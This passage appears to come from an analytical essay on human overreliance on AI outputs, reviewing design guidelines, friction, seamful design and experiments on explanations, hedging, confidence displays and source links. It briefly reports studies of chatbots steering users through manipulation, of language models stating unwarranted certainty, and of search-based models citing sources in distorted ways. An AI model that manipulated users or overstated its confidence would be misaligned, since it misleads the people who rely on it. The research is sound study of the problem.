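Starting near "accept" more than doubles overreliance, as the critics fear. With a fairly good AI, it also improves accuracy, because the person wrongly rejects far fewer correct outputs. Leaning towards acceptance is therefore a mistake only if the leaning is stronger than the AI's record justifies. Xu and colleagues want to use friction to return people to a neutral start, which would lower accuracy in the last row. They have not fitted the model to any data, so it is unknown whether easy interfaces move the starting point at all.

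### An assistant that passes inspection

The manager's assistant could satisfy all 18 of Microsoft's guidelines and still give her the wrong figure. Here is one way to build it:

| Guidelines | What the assistant does | Help with the wrong 4% |
|---|---|---|
| G1, G2 | States that it summarises reports and that about one summary in ten contains a wrong figure | A general reason to check |
| G3, G4, G7 | Offers a summary when she opens a long report, at the press of a button | None |
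| G5, G6 | Writes politely and avoids stereotypes | None |
| G8, G9 | Lets her dismiss or edit the summary in place | Only after she notices the error |
| G10 | Asks what she wants if her request is ambiguous | None, because her request was clear |
| G11 | Explains that it included cost growth because she is preparing a budget | Explains why the figure is there, but not whether it is right |
| G12, G13 | Remembers her last request and learns her preferred length | None |
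| G14 to G18 | Changes cautiously, takes feedback, offers settings and announces updates | None |

An evaluator could tick every row without comparing a single figure with the report.

G2 comes closest to preventing the error. *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* (2021), Microsoft's fuller explanation of this guideline, names automation bias and warns that judges who over-trust an AI's recommendations may make harmful sentencing decisions. The claim that the guidelines omit the problem is therefore true of the short 2019 list, but not of all the material Microsoft has published to explain it.

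The page offers four design patterns. Two of them match the precision of the interface's language and numbers to the system's performance. The assistant could write "costs appear to have grown by about 4%", but if it hedged every figure, the correct ones would look as doubtful as the wrong ones. Another pattern is to report performance, as the assistant already does by stating that one summary in ten contains an error. If each summary contains thirty statements, roughly one statement in 300 is wrong. At a minute per check, the manager would spend an average of five hours finding each error. She might sensibly decide not to check, even though she had read and understood the notice.

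The remaining pattern is to alert users when performance is low. An alert beside the 4% could have led her to the right table, but only if the system could detect that the figure was doubtful.

Microsoft's *HAX Design Library*, an online collection of examples for the guidelines, lists uncertainty highlighting, critiques by an AI and "AI-framed questioning" under G2. A team that browses the library could find help with checking a particular output. But the assistant's notice already satisfies the wording of G2, so an evaluator has no clear grounds to demand more.

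### Friction, microboundaries and seams

The argument is older than chatbots. *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions* (Cox, Gould and Cecchinato, 2016) observes that usability best practice puts ease first and removes difficulties so that users don't become frustrated and leave. It argues that some of these difficulties are useful, and proposes the microboundary, a small obstacle that stops people from rushing into an action and gives them a moment to reflect. The paper compares this to keeping a credit card in a block of ice, since the owner can still use the card but has time to reconsider while the ice melts.

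The theory behind this divides thinking into a fast, automatic mode (System 1) and a slower, deliberate one (System 2). A microboundary is meant to move a person from the first to the second. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Soboczenski and others in which participants copied numbers into a computer more accurately when the numbers were harder to read, with no measurable loss of time. But those participants were doing the copying themselves. In the manager's case, the assistant had already copied the number wrongly, and making the 4% harder to read would not have corrected it.

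Another of their examples fits the manager better. People who keep a food diary tend to lose weight, and Cox and colleagues suggest this is partly because the effort of recording each meal makes them stop and think about what they are eating. A wearable camera could collect the same data automatically, but it would not make people stop and think. An assistant that reads a report for someone may similarly remove a chance to notice things. If the manager had looked up the cost figures herself, she would have seen the table with 14% in it.

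Cox and colleagues wanted short, deliberate obstacles, but did not conclude that designers should abandon the principles of good design. They warned that people who have to wait too long turn to other tasks.

Seamful design comes from research on ubiquitous computing, which builds computers into everyday surroundings. In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, Chalmers and MacColl questioned the assumption that designers must always hide the seams between a system's parts. These seams include uncertainty in what a sensor detects, and users can benefit from knowing about them. *Seamful Design*, by Chalmers, MacColl and Bell, gives the familiar example of the signal strength shown on a mobile phone, which reveals a weakness of the network. People use this information, sometimes as an excuse for ending a call.

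Later work applied the idea to AI. According to *Sensible AI* (2022), seamless and effortless tools can lead people to reason automatically and use a model's output without enough deliberation. To counter this, it suggests prompting a doctor looking at a predicted diagnosis to view similar cases with different diagnoses. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) looks for seams in the gaps between what designers assumed and what happens in real use. The manager's assistant has such a gap if its designers tested it on plain prose and she gives it reports full of tables. A note about tables would show her the seam without slowing the assistant.

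This example suggests that a product can reveal seams and still be easy to use. *PatchLens* (2026) cites Inman and Ribes, who reject the idea that seamful and seamless design are competing approaches, because no system reveals everything. Designers therefore have to choose which seams to reveal, and they can keep most of the product seamless.

In *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, Chen and Schmidt (2024) draw on behavioural science to link frictionless AI to overreliance through "algorithm appreciation", people's preference in some situations for an algorithm's advice over a human's. They also group useful friction by whether it helps people control themselves, interrupts habits, prompts action or makes room for exploration. One of their examples of prompting action is Tesla's requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel while the car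 steers.

Chen and Schmidt's categories are broad enough to include features that add hardly any effort. They count the notice under ChatGPT's input box, which encourages users to verify information, as friction that reduces over-reliance. But users don't have to click the notice or even read it. It is the kind of "warning sticker" that Vorvoreanu criticised, and the manager's assistant could display one without delaying her.

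### A count of research papers

Xu and colleagues also tried to measure how strongly research favours ease. They collected about 8,000 papers on AI and human-computer interaction, dated from 2023 to 9 March 2026. A zero-shot classifier, a language model that sorts texts by a description of each category without training on labelled examples, read the titles and abstracts. It chose among three categories:

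- a "frictionless" one, described as "optimizing system efficiency, seamless interaction, and reducing user effort"
- machine autonomy and AI agents
- human agency, including critical thinking and the prevention of automation bias

Xu and colleagues kept the 1,223 papers for which the classifier gave one category a probability of at least 0.7. Of those from 2026, it labelled 67.3% as frictionless, 19.6% as about machine autonomy and 13.1% as about human agency, down from 19.1% in 2025.

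These figures fit the critics' view that the field puts ease ahead of judgment, but they are weak evidence about guidelines. The count covers research papers, not the advice that product teams follow. It also leaves out 85% of the original collection. A paper that tried to balance ease with careful judgment would be among the most likely to be excluded, because the classifier would divide its probability between two categories.

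The labels are uncertain too. Two experts coded 200 of the papers, agreed on 75% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The classifier matched their final labels 87% of the time, but 79% of the sample was frictionless, so giving every paper that label would have matched 79% of the time. Of the 29 papers that the experts assigned to machine autonomy, the classifier labelled 15 correctly and 12 as frictionless. Xu and colleagues explain that researchers often promote agents in the language of seamless interaction.

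Even with perfect labels, the larger problem would remain that reducing users' effort is different from encouraging uncritical acceptance. A paper on linking every figure in a summary to its source would fit the frictionless description well because such links reduce effort, but they would also have helped the manager catch the error.

Xu and colleagues have a broader concern than overreliance. They consider one-click acceptance a failure "regardless of the output's objective accuracy", because the person hasn't reasoned. They would still object if the assistant had correctly written 14% and the manager had forwarded it at once. It is reasonable to care about people's reasoning for its own sake, but evidence that people think less doesn't by itself show that they accept more errors.

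### What the causal claim would need

One reply to the critics is that a guideline doesn't cause a risk by failing to mention it. The manager might have forwarded the 4% from a clumsy assistant as readily as from a smooth one, or more readily if the clumsy one had used up her time. Xu and colleagues accept part of this, writing that cluttered screens and slow responses drain working memory without helping people think. They would also ban artificial debate between AI agents in low-stakes information searches. So even strong critics of ease don't recommend simply breaking the usability guidelines.

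To show that a guideline increases overreliance, researchers would have to compare people's reliance with and without it. They could give two groups the same summaries with planted errors, apply the guideline in only one group's interface, and count the wrong figures accepted and the correct ones rejected. They would need to test guidelines separately, because G7 might increase overreliance while G2 reduced it, and a test of the whole list could hide both effects. Amershi and colleagues tried out the 18 guidelines, but their study can't provide this evidence because nobody recorded which outputs users accepted.

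Comparing rates could also miss a real effect. Suppose one summary in ten contains a wrong figure, and the manager misses three-quarters of these errors whatever the interface. If easy invocation leads her to request twenty summaries a month instead of four, she will forward an average of 1.5 wrong figures a month instead of 0.3. Her overreliance rate is 75% in both cases, but five times as many errors reach her colleagues. Whether this makes the budget worse depends on whether she would have read the other sixteen reports herself, and on how many mistakes she makes when she does read them.

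## The argument that good usability protects judgment

Defenders of usability can agree with the critics of ease that people save mental effort when they can, yet draw the opposite conclusion. If the manager forwarded the 4% figure because finding the right table would have taken too long, the assistant was hard to use in the respect that mattered most, and the remedy is to make checking easier. On this view, a product that writes fluent text in seconds but hides its errors has poor usability, however pleasant it is. Microsoft takes a version of this position when it blames overreliance on designs that make errors hard to spot.

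The argument can be tested because it predicts that making outputs easier to check will lead people to accept fewer wrong ones, even without a delay or extra step to slow them down.

### Choosing whether to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) draws on behavioural economics to present a cost-benefit model of how people choose between doing a task alone, checking an AI's answer, and accepting it unchecked. Each option has drawbacks, such as effort and time, and benefits, such as payment or a good result at work. In the model, people weigh these, often without noticing, and choose the option that seems to offer the best balance.

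Vasconcelos and colleagues state the model in words, but a simplified version of one part fits in a line. Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong one, *c* the cost of checking, and *d* the chance that a check reveals an error if there is one. Checking then beats accepting if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the model to explain why earlier experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. In one experiment, people judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photo, and the AI explained its answer by listing the ingredients. Estimating each ingredient and adding them up is about as much work as judging the whole meal, so the explanation didn't make checking any easier and, according to the model, people should ignore it.

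### What a link to the source is worth

Suppose the manager needs five minutes to find a figure in the forty-page report, but only thirty seconds if the assistant links the figure to its source passage, and that checking always catches an error if there is one. The table shows how large the loss from a wrong figure must be, in working time, before checking is worthwhile.

| Chance that the figure is wrong | Loss that justifies a five-minute check | Loss that justifies a thirty-second check |
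|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2% | 4 hours 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 1 in 300 | 25 hours | 2 hours 30 minutes |

If a wrong figure in the budget takes two hours to correct, the five-minute check saves time on average only when the chance of error is above 4.2% (5 ÷ 120). With the link, that threshold falls to 0.4%. At an error rate of 2%, a manager who cares only about saving time should therefore check the figure only if she has the link, though she is equally careful either way.

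### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model on 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits was the right one for a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so they had little reason to simply defer to the AI. Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could spot the error.

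The mazes measured 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). A path saves little effort in a small maze, which people can solve at a glance, but a lot in a large one. The table gives the main results on overreliance. The range in brackets is a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect if the statistical model is right.

| Study | Change | Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance |
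|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding a highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | Adding a highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1 | Adding a highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2 | Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3 | Adding a path that stops where it hits a wall | Hard | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
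| 4 | Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 4 | Adding a highlighted path | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

Vasconcelos and colleagues don't state the scale of these estimates. They are probably log-odds, which would explain why a condition with no overreliance produced an estimate above 40. If so, someone who accepts half of the wrong answers in hard mazes would accept only about 15% with the highlighted path in Study 1.

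Study 1 (340 people) supports the central prediction. The path clearly reduced overreliance only in hard mazes, where it saved the most work. In an exploratory analysis, the path also made people's final answers in hard mazes more accurate, so they had not simply become more reluctant to accept the AI's answers.

In Study 2, 170 new participants got the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path but helped no more than the answer alone. This is good evidence for the usability view, because the two formats differed only in the effort needed to use them.

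Study 3 took this further by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 new participants accepted a wrong answer. The result is striking, but each participant saw only about three wrong answers. The design also required software that could detect when the AI had broken a rule. This is simple in a maze, and a program could perhaps compare the figures in a summary with those in a report. But in many tasks, a system that could mark its errors so reliably could also correct them.

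In Study 4, 114 people completed some mazes for a one-cent bonus each and others for fifty cents each. They overrelied less when the bonus was higher, as the model predicts for a larger benefit. Highlighting the path had more than twice the estimated effect of raising the bonus, although a fifty-cent bonus is a weak proxy for professional consequences.

In Study 5, 76 people were willing to give up credits for explanations that saved them effort in checking the AI's suggestions. They repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, earning 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation as well, earning fewer. The explanation's price changed after each choice to approximate the point where both options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written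 directions.

Before using the mazes, which fit the theory unusually well, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted in one paragraph or in five. They found no large effect, so they stopped early and did not report the values. They suggest that even five paragraphs were easy to skim, and many participants did describe skimming. Their explanation is plausible, and a forty-page report would be a harder test. Still, the Wikipedia task is much closer to the manager's task than a maze is.

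### Answers that people can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's answer, and that whether it faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer matters much less. The paper compares a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take hours to find but only a moment to check.

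The same kind of explanation can pass this test in one task and fail it in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, which may be negative. Source links would help the manager because a source can confirm the cost figure directly, as the biography confirms Einstein's birthplace.

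Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier studies to see when a person and an AI together were more accurate than either alone. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five of these tasks, and all five showed this gain in accuracy. Three of the other 24 tasks also showed it, even when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published. The maze experiments are also one of their five successes, so the two papers are not fully independent. The table reports accuracy, which can improve even if overreliance does not fall.

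### Effort and underreliance

People can also reject good output when it is hard to check. Fok and Weld point out that without the highlighted path, a person facing a maze has to solve it, trust the AI blindly or disregard it. A trusting user then accepts the AI's errors, and a suspicious one rejects its correct answers. Easier checking could help both by letting them judge each answer on its merits. By contrast, friction in the earlier example with 100 cases reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

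The manager's summary contains thirty statements. Checking them all at five minutes each would take two and a half hours. If she could read the report and write the summary herself in two hours, a rule that she must check every statement would make using the assistant slower than working without it. She would have good reason to stop using it, or to ignore the rule and say she had followed it. With links, checking every statement would take fifteen minutes, much less time than writing the summary herself.

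Real users face similar pressures. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to examine an AI's explanation for each patient and instead asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Passi and colleagues note that generative AI adds to this burden by quickly producing large amounts of text.

Defenders of usability can argue that friction may drive people to abandon a product, and that safeguards can't protect people who have stopped using it. But it is sensible to abandon an assistant that is bad at a task. The risk of underreliance is therefore a reason to remove only the steps that don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

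### Tests with language models

Recent experiments have tested ways to make text written by language models easier to check, with mixed results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong; one, for example, placed a Scottish study in Alberta. To check each answer, one group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

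Both aids made people faster. Those who saw the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, which is consistent with the usability view. Those who saw the explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although its output sometimes included objections. Other kinds of explanation might do less harm, but these results show that an aid can speed up a decision without helping people verify the answer.

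*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with highlighting. Its method marks key facts in a question and the places where the model's answer uses them. The highlights cut the average time people took to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and helped them recognise correct answers. But when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people believe it, probably because they show which facts the model used but not whether it reasoned correctly from them.

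In the cost-benefit model, the explanations and highlights lowered *c*, the cost of checking, but apparently also lowered *d*, the chance that a check reveals an error. Both the explanations and the highlights would look like improvements in a usability test that recorded only time and satisfaction.

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a tool that is more promising for the manager. It splits each sentence of a summary into separate claims and links every claim to evidence in the sources. In a user study, people verified summaries better with it than with a baseline that offered citations and access to the sources. This suggests that the way an interface arranges evidence affects how well people verify summaries, even when the evidence is already available.

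Warnings that required little effort from users also helped them resist manipulative chatbots in one experiment. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, found that warnings shown at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of steered recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Requiring a written response to the warning had no clear added benefit. The experiment measured compliance with manipulation rather than acceptance of errors, so it supports the usability view only indirectly.

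### Where cheap checking runs out

For many outputs, no source passage can show whether they are correct. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where even perfect knowledge of the case leaves the outcome uncertain. Summaries have a more ordinary version of this problem, because a link can show that the 14% is in the report but not that the summary includes everything important. One participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) did not verify the AI's output because it seemed to "summarize all key information", which is hard to know without reading the original. Irons and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people who check against retrieved passages work faster but miss more key information.

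People also need enough knowledge to recognise an error. Suppose the table in the report lists cost growth before and after inflation, at 14% and 4%. A manager who doesn't know which one the budget requires could follow the link, find the 4% and forward it with more confidence than before. For her, *d* is close to zero, and a faster check won't help. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of the participants described checking according to the likely consequences of an error, much as the model predicts. Another 11% said they never checked, and a lack of expertise seemed to explain most failures to check.

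Checking also takes longer where internet connections are unreliable, mobile data is expensive or good sources are behind paywalls, as *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out. A link that the manager can follow in thirty seconds at the office may be useless to a colleague working elsewhere.

Rare errors are harder to deal with. If one statement in 300 is wrong and each error loses the manager two hours, even a thirty-second check takes more time on average than it saves. Her best strategy is then to accept every statement, which makes her overreliance 100%.

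She may also become worse at noticing errors as they become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common. In one of its studies, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. The labellers were not checking AI output, but if the same holds for that task, a more accurate AI would lower both *e* and *d*, and people would have even less reason to check.

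Another assumption of the model is that people weigh the losses they expect to bear themselves. If the manager spends only thirty minutes of the two hours needed to repair the budget, and her colleagues do the rest, the linked check is worth her time only when the chance of error is above 1.7%. For the organisation as a whole, it is worth doing above 0.4%. Between these rates, an assistant can serve the manager well and still leave her with a good reason not to check figures that her colleagues would want her to check.

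## Whether explanations, uncertainty and sources reduce overreliance

Most of the protections in the guidelines give people more information about an output. An explanation gives reasons for an answer, an expression of uncertainty indicates how likely the answer is to be right, and a source shows where to check it. None of these requires the user to do anything, so a product team can add them without slowing users down.

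As in the earlier friction example, people who accept fewer wrong answers may also reject more right ones. The information helps them judge answers only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

### Explanations

Many early studies found that people became more accurate when an AI gave reasons for its answers. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that when the AI is more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't improve their judgment. In one of those studies, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

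Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, and recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in law school admission tests, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

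The explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% when they also saw the AI's reasons. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and on beer reviews these two effects nearly cancelled out.

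Book reviews were an exception, where the explanation raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and may have learned to rely on it less after seeing a few obvious ones. Unlike the manager with the forty-page report, participants found out after every question whether they had been right.

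The team also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which also gave reasons for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Someone who rightly distrusts an answer still has to find a better one, just as the manager would still need to look up the 14% if an explanation made her suspicious of the 4%.

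Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, similarly conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. They drew on mostly different evidence, reviewing 35 journal articles with 19,774 participants in total and excluding conference papers such as Bansal and colleagues'.

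In one study they describe, by Rezazade Mehrizi and others, radiologists read mammograms with heat maps that marked the areas that led to the AI's suggestion. The maps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the maps tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the marked areas and neglected the rest. The differences between the groups were not significant overall, so this result is weaker than Bansal and colleagues'.

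Making explanations simpler or more complex doesn't reliably reduce overreliance. Romeo and Conti cite one study in which complex explanations added to people's mental load, and another in which very simple ones left people most vulnerable to wrong recommendations. They think getting people to verify the output is more promising. In an experiment on personnel selection by Kupfer and others, people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. However, people checked less when dashboards heavily condensed the data, and their decisions were no worse, so the amount of checking isn't a good measure of decision quality.

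An explanation can also make an AI's answer easier to check. For example, in maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a highlighted path reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard. The highlights in the beer reviews, like those in Fok and Weld's film-review example, gave less help with checking.

### Doubt expressed in words

Designers can also have the AI say that it might be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes/no medical questions. Most participants saw responses from a fictional search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. They could open its links, search the web or use any other resource.

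One group saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. In a second group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI, so agreement for this group means how often participants happened to give the answer the AI would have given.

| Group | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
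|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

AI answers that expressed doubt in the first person significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal doubt had effects in the same direction, but they were too small to be significant. People without AI were the most accurate, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time and nearly everyone without it searched the web.

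In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues looked at right and wrong answers separately. People who saw plain answers accepted 67% of the wrong ones and rejected 11.5% of the right ones. In the first-person group, people accepted 56.4% of wrong answers without an expression of doubt and 48.0% of those with one. For right answers, the rates were 92.2% and 89.2%. The differences were larger in the group that saw impersonal expressions of doubt, where acceptance fell from 67.2% to 52.0% for wrong answers and from 94.8% to 83.1% for right ones when doubt was expressed.

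The first-person wording therefore did not have a larger effect than the other wording on the answers that included it. The group that saw it did better overall partly because they were also more careful with wrong answers that expressed no doubt. Perhaps seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers lowers people's opinion of all the system's answers. The comparison between the two wordings is tentative because the estimates are based on only four right and four wrong answers.

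Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. People's accuracy still improved, probably because the doubt prompted some of them to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged answers. Users without the time or means to check could not have benefited in this way.

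### Whether the doubt tracks the errors

For someone who doesn't check, the benefit of hedging can be calculated. Suppose the person accepts a share *a* of plain answers and a smaller share *b* of hedged ones. If the system hedges a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *r* of its right answers, then

acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers = (*w* − *r*) × (*a* − *b*).

The wording affects only the second factor, but the effect can be large. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 0% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of the time for "I'm completely sure it's". But if the system hedges right and wrong answers equally often, *w* − *r* is zero, and no wording can help people tell them apart.

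In an invented example, an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 20 of them wrong. It hedges 24 of its answers, either at random or mostly on questions it gets wrong. The user accepts 90% of the plain answers and 40% of the hedged ones.

| | No hedges | 24 hedges at random | 16 hedges on wrong answers, 8 on right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 78% | 78% |
| Overreliance | 90% | 78% | 50% |
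| Underreliance | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| Final accuracy | 74% | 67% | 78% |

Random hedging reduces overreliance, but it makes the user's decisions worse because most of the answers they now reject are right. The acceptance rate is the same in both hedged versions, so it doesn't measure this difference.

A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, is the extreme case. It applies to every answer, right or wrong, so *w* and *r* are both 1, and it can't indicate which answer to doubt. It may still lead people to check. Romeo and Conti report that participants in an experiment by Kupfer and others checked more after learning that the AI could make errors, whereas stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. This is some support for telling people about errors, but small print beneath a text box is easier to overlook than a briefing in an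 experiment.

Some systems can report lower confidence where they are more likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues adjusted their review classifier's confidence scores to match its accuracy more closely. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the classifier's eight mistakes fell in the half where its confidence was below the median. A user who checked only that half could have caught almost all the errors.

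Language models are less dependable at expressing uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people read a plain statement as a confident one, and that the human raters whose judgments help train these models often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a number on a scale. For the manager's purposes, the rate may be higher than even 14%, because a model that misreads a table may have no sign that anything is uncertain.

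Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page in its design library, recommends that systems express doubt in the first person as a way of following G2, the guideline on making clear how well a system works. One of its sample phrases is "I am 60% confident that…", but the experiment it cites, by Kim and colleagues, did not test percentages. If the model makes up the number, the phrase may look more precise than an ordinary expression of doubt but be less reliable. A team would need to compare the stated confidence with actual errors before testing the wording on users.

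Showing uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily help either. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, marking uncertainty on individual tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model produces) made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. They may have taken the unmarked parts as confirmed. When uncertain relations within the answer were marked instead, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. People apparently used these more detailed markings as a substitute for other evidence, whereas Kim and colleagues' simple hedges seem to have led people to look for it.

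### Confidence displays beside explanations

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared confidence displays with explanations in a task with more serious consequences, planning meals for people with diabetes. Each of 108 participants made 20 decisions. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, then saw it again with one of six kinds of support. These included a text explanation, a visual explanation that highlighted parts of the image, and a display of the AI's confidence beside an estimate of the participant's own.

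The AI was right in 77.5% of the decisions, but its suggestions raised participants' accuracy only from 64.6% to 67.5%. Participants would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They also often misjudged when to follow the AI. They switched to a wrong answer in 94 of the 203 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, and corrected themselves in 200 of the 481 cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right.

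Better support could improve these figures a lot, and the confidence display helped most. With it, participants were significantly more accurate and engaged more with the decision. The results for explanations are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent. According to the abstract, text explanations improved accuracy, but according to the results section, visual ones did, and several other kinds of support, apparently including text, produced no significant gain.

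The experiment is modest evidence for showing confidence, and weak evidence that it protects people from wrong suggestions. Only 18 people used each kind of support, and they saw it on their third attempt at each question, so extra time to think may explain some of the improvement. The display also included an estimate of the participant's performance, which an ordinary assistant rarely has. And because the AI was right most of the time, people could have become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often.

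### Sources and contradictions

Unlike explanations and expressions of uncertainty, sources let people check an answer against something other than the AI. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In 11 cases, participants reached the right answer even though ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of these they had checked sources. One question involved doubling grains of rice on the squares of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant noticed only after looking at the sources.

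The researchers also encouraged these participants to question ChatGPT further, for example by asking for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons its answer might be wrong. Participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8.

In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. A fictional assistant was right on half of them. Its responses gave an answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both an explanation and sources. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web themselves.

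| Response | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| With sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| With explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers often sounded more plausible. The experiment's rates of overreliance are therefore probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions.

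Explanations again increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in overreliance, though it also led people to accept more right answers.

The best format for accurate decisions depends on how accurate the AI is. Assuming people behaved the same way with a better AI, sources alone would lead to more accurate final answers than sources with an explanation only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, final accuracy would be 74% with both and 69% with sources alone. Adding explanations may therefore raise both overall accuracy and overreliance.

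Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a source, and only 45 opened one in all four tasks that offered them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may click more, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Even those who clicked accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

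Ordinary products don't always offer sources that good. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined answers from language models that search the web and found that 30.6% of the citations distorted their sources. People who open those links may notice the distortion, but others may never check. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

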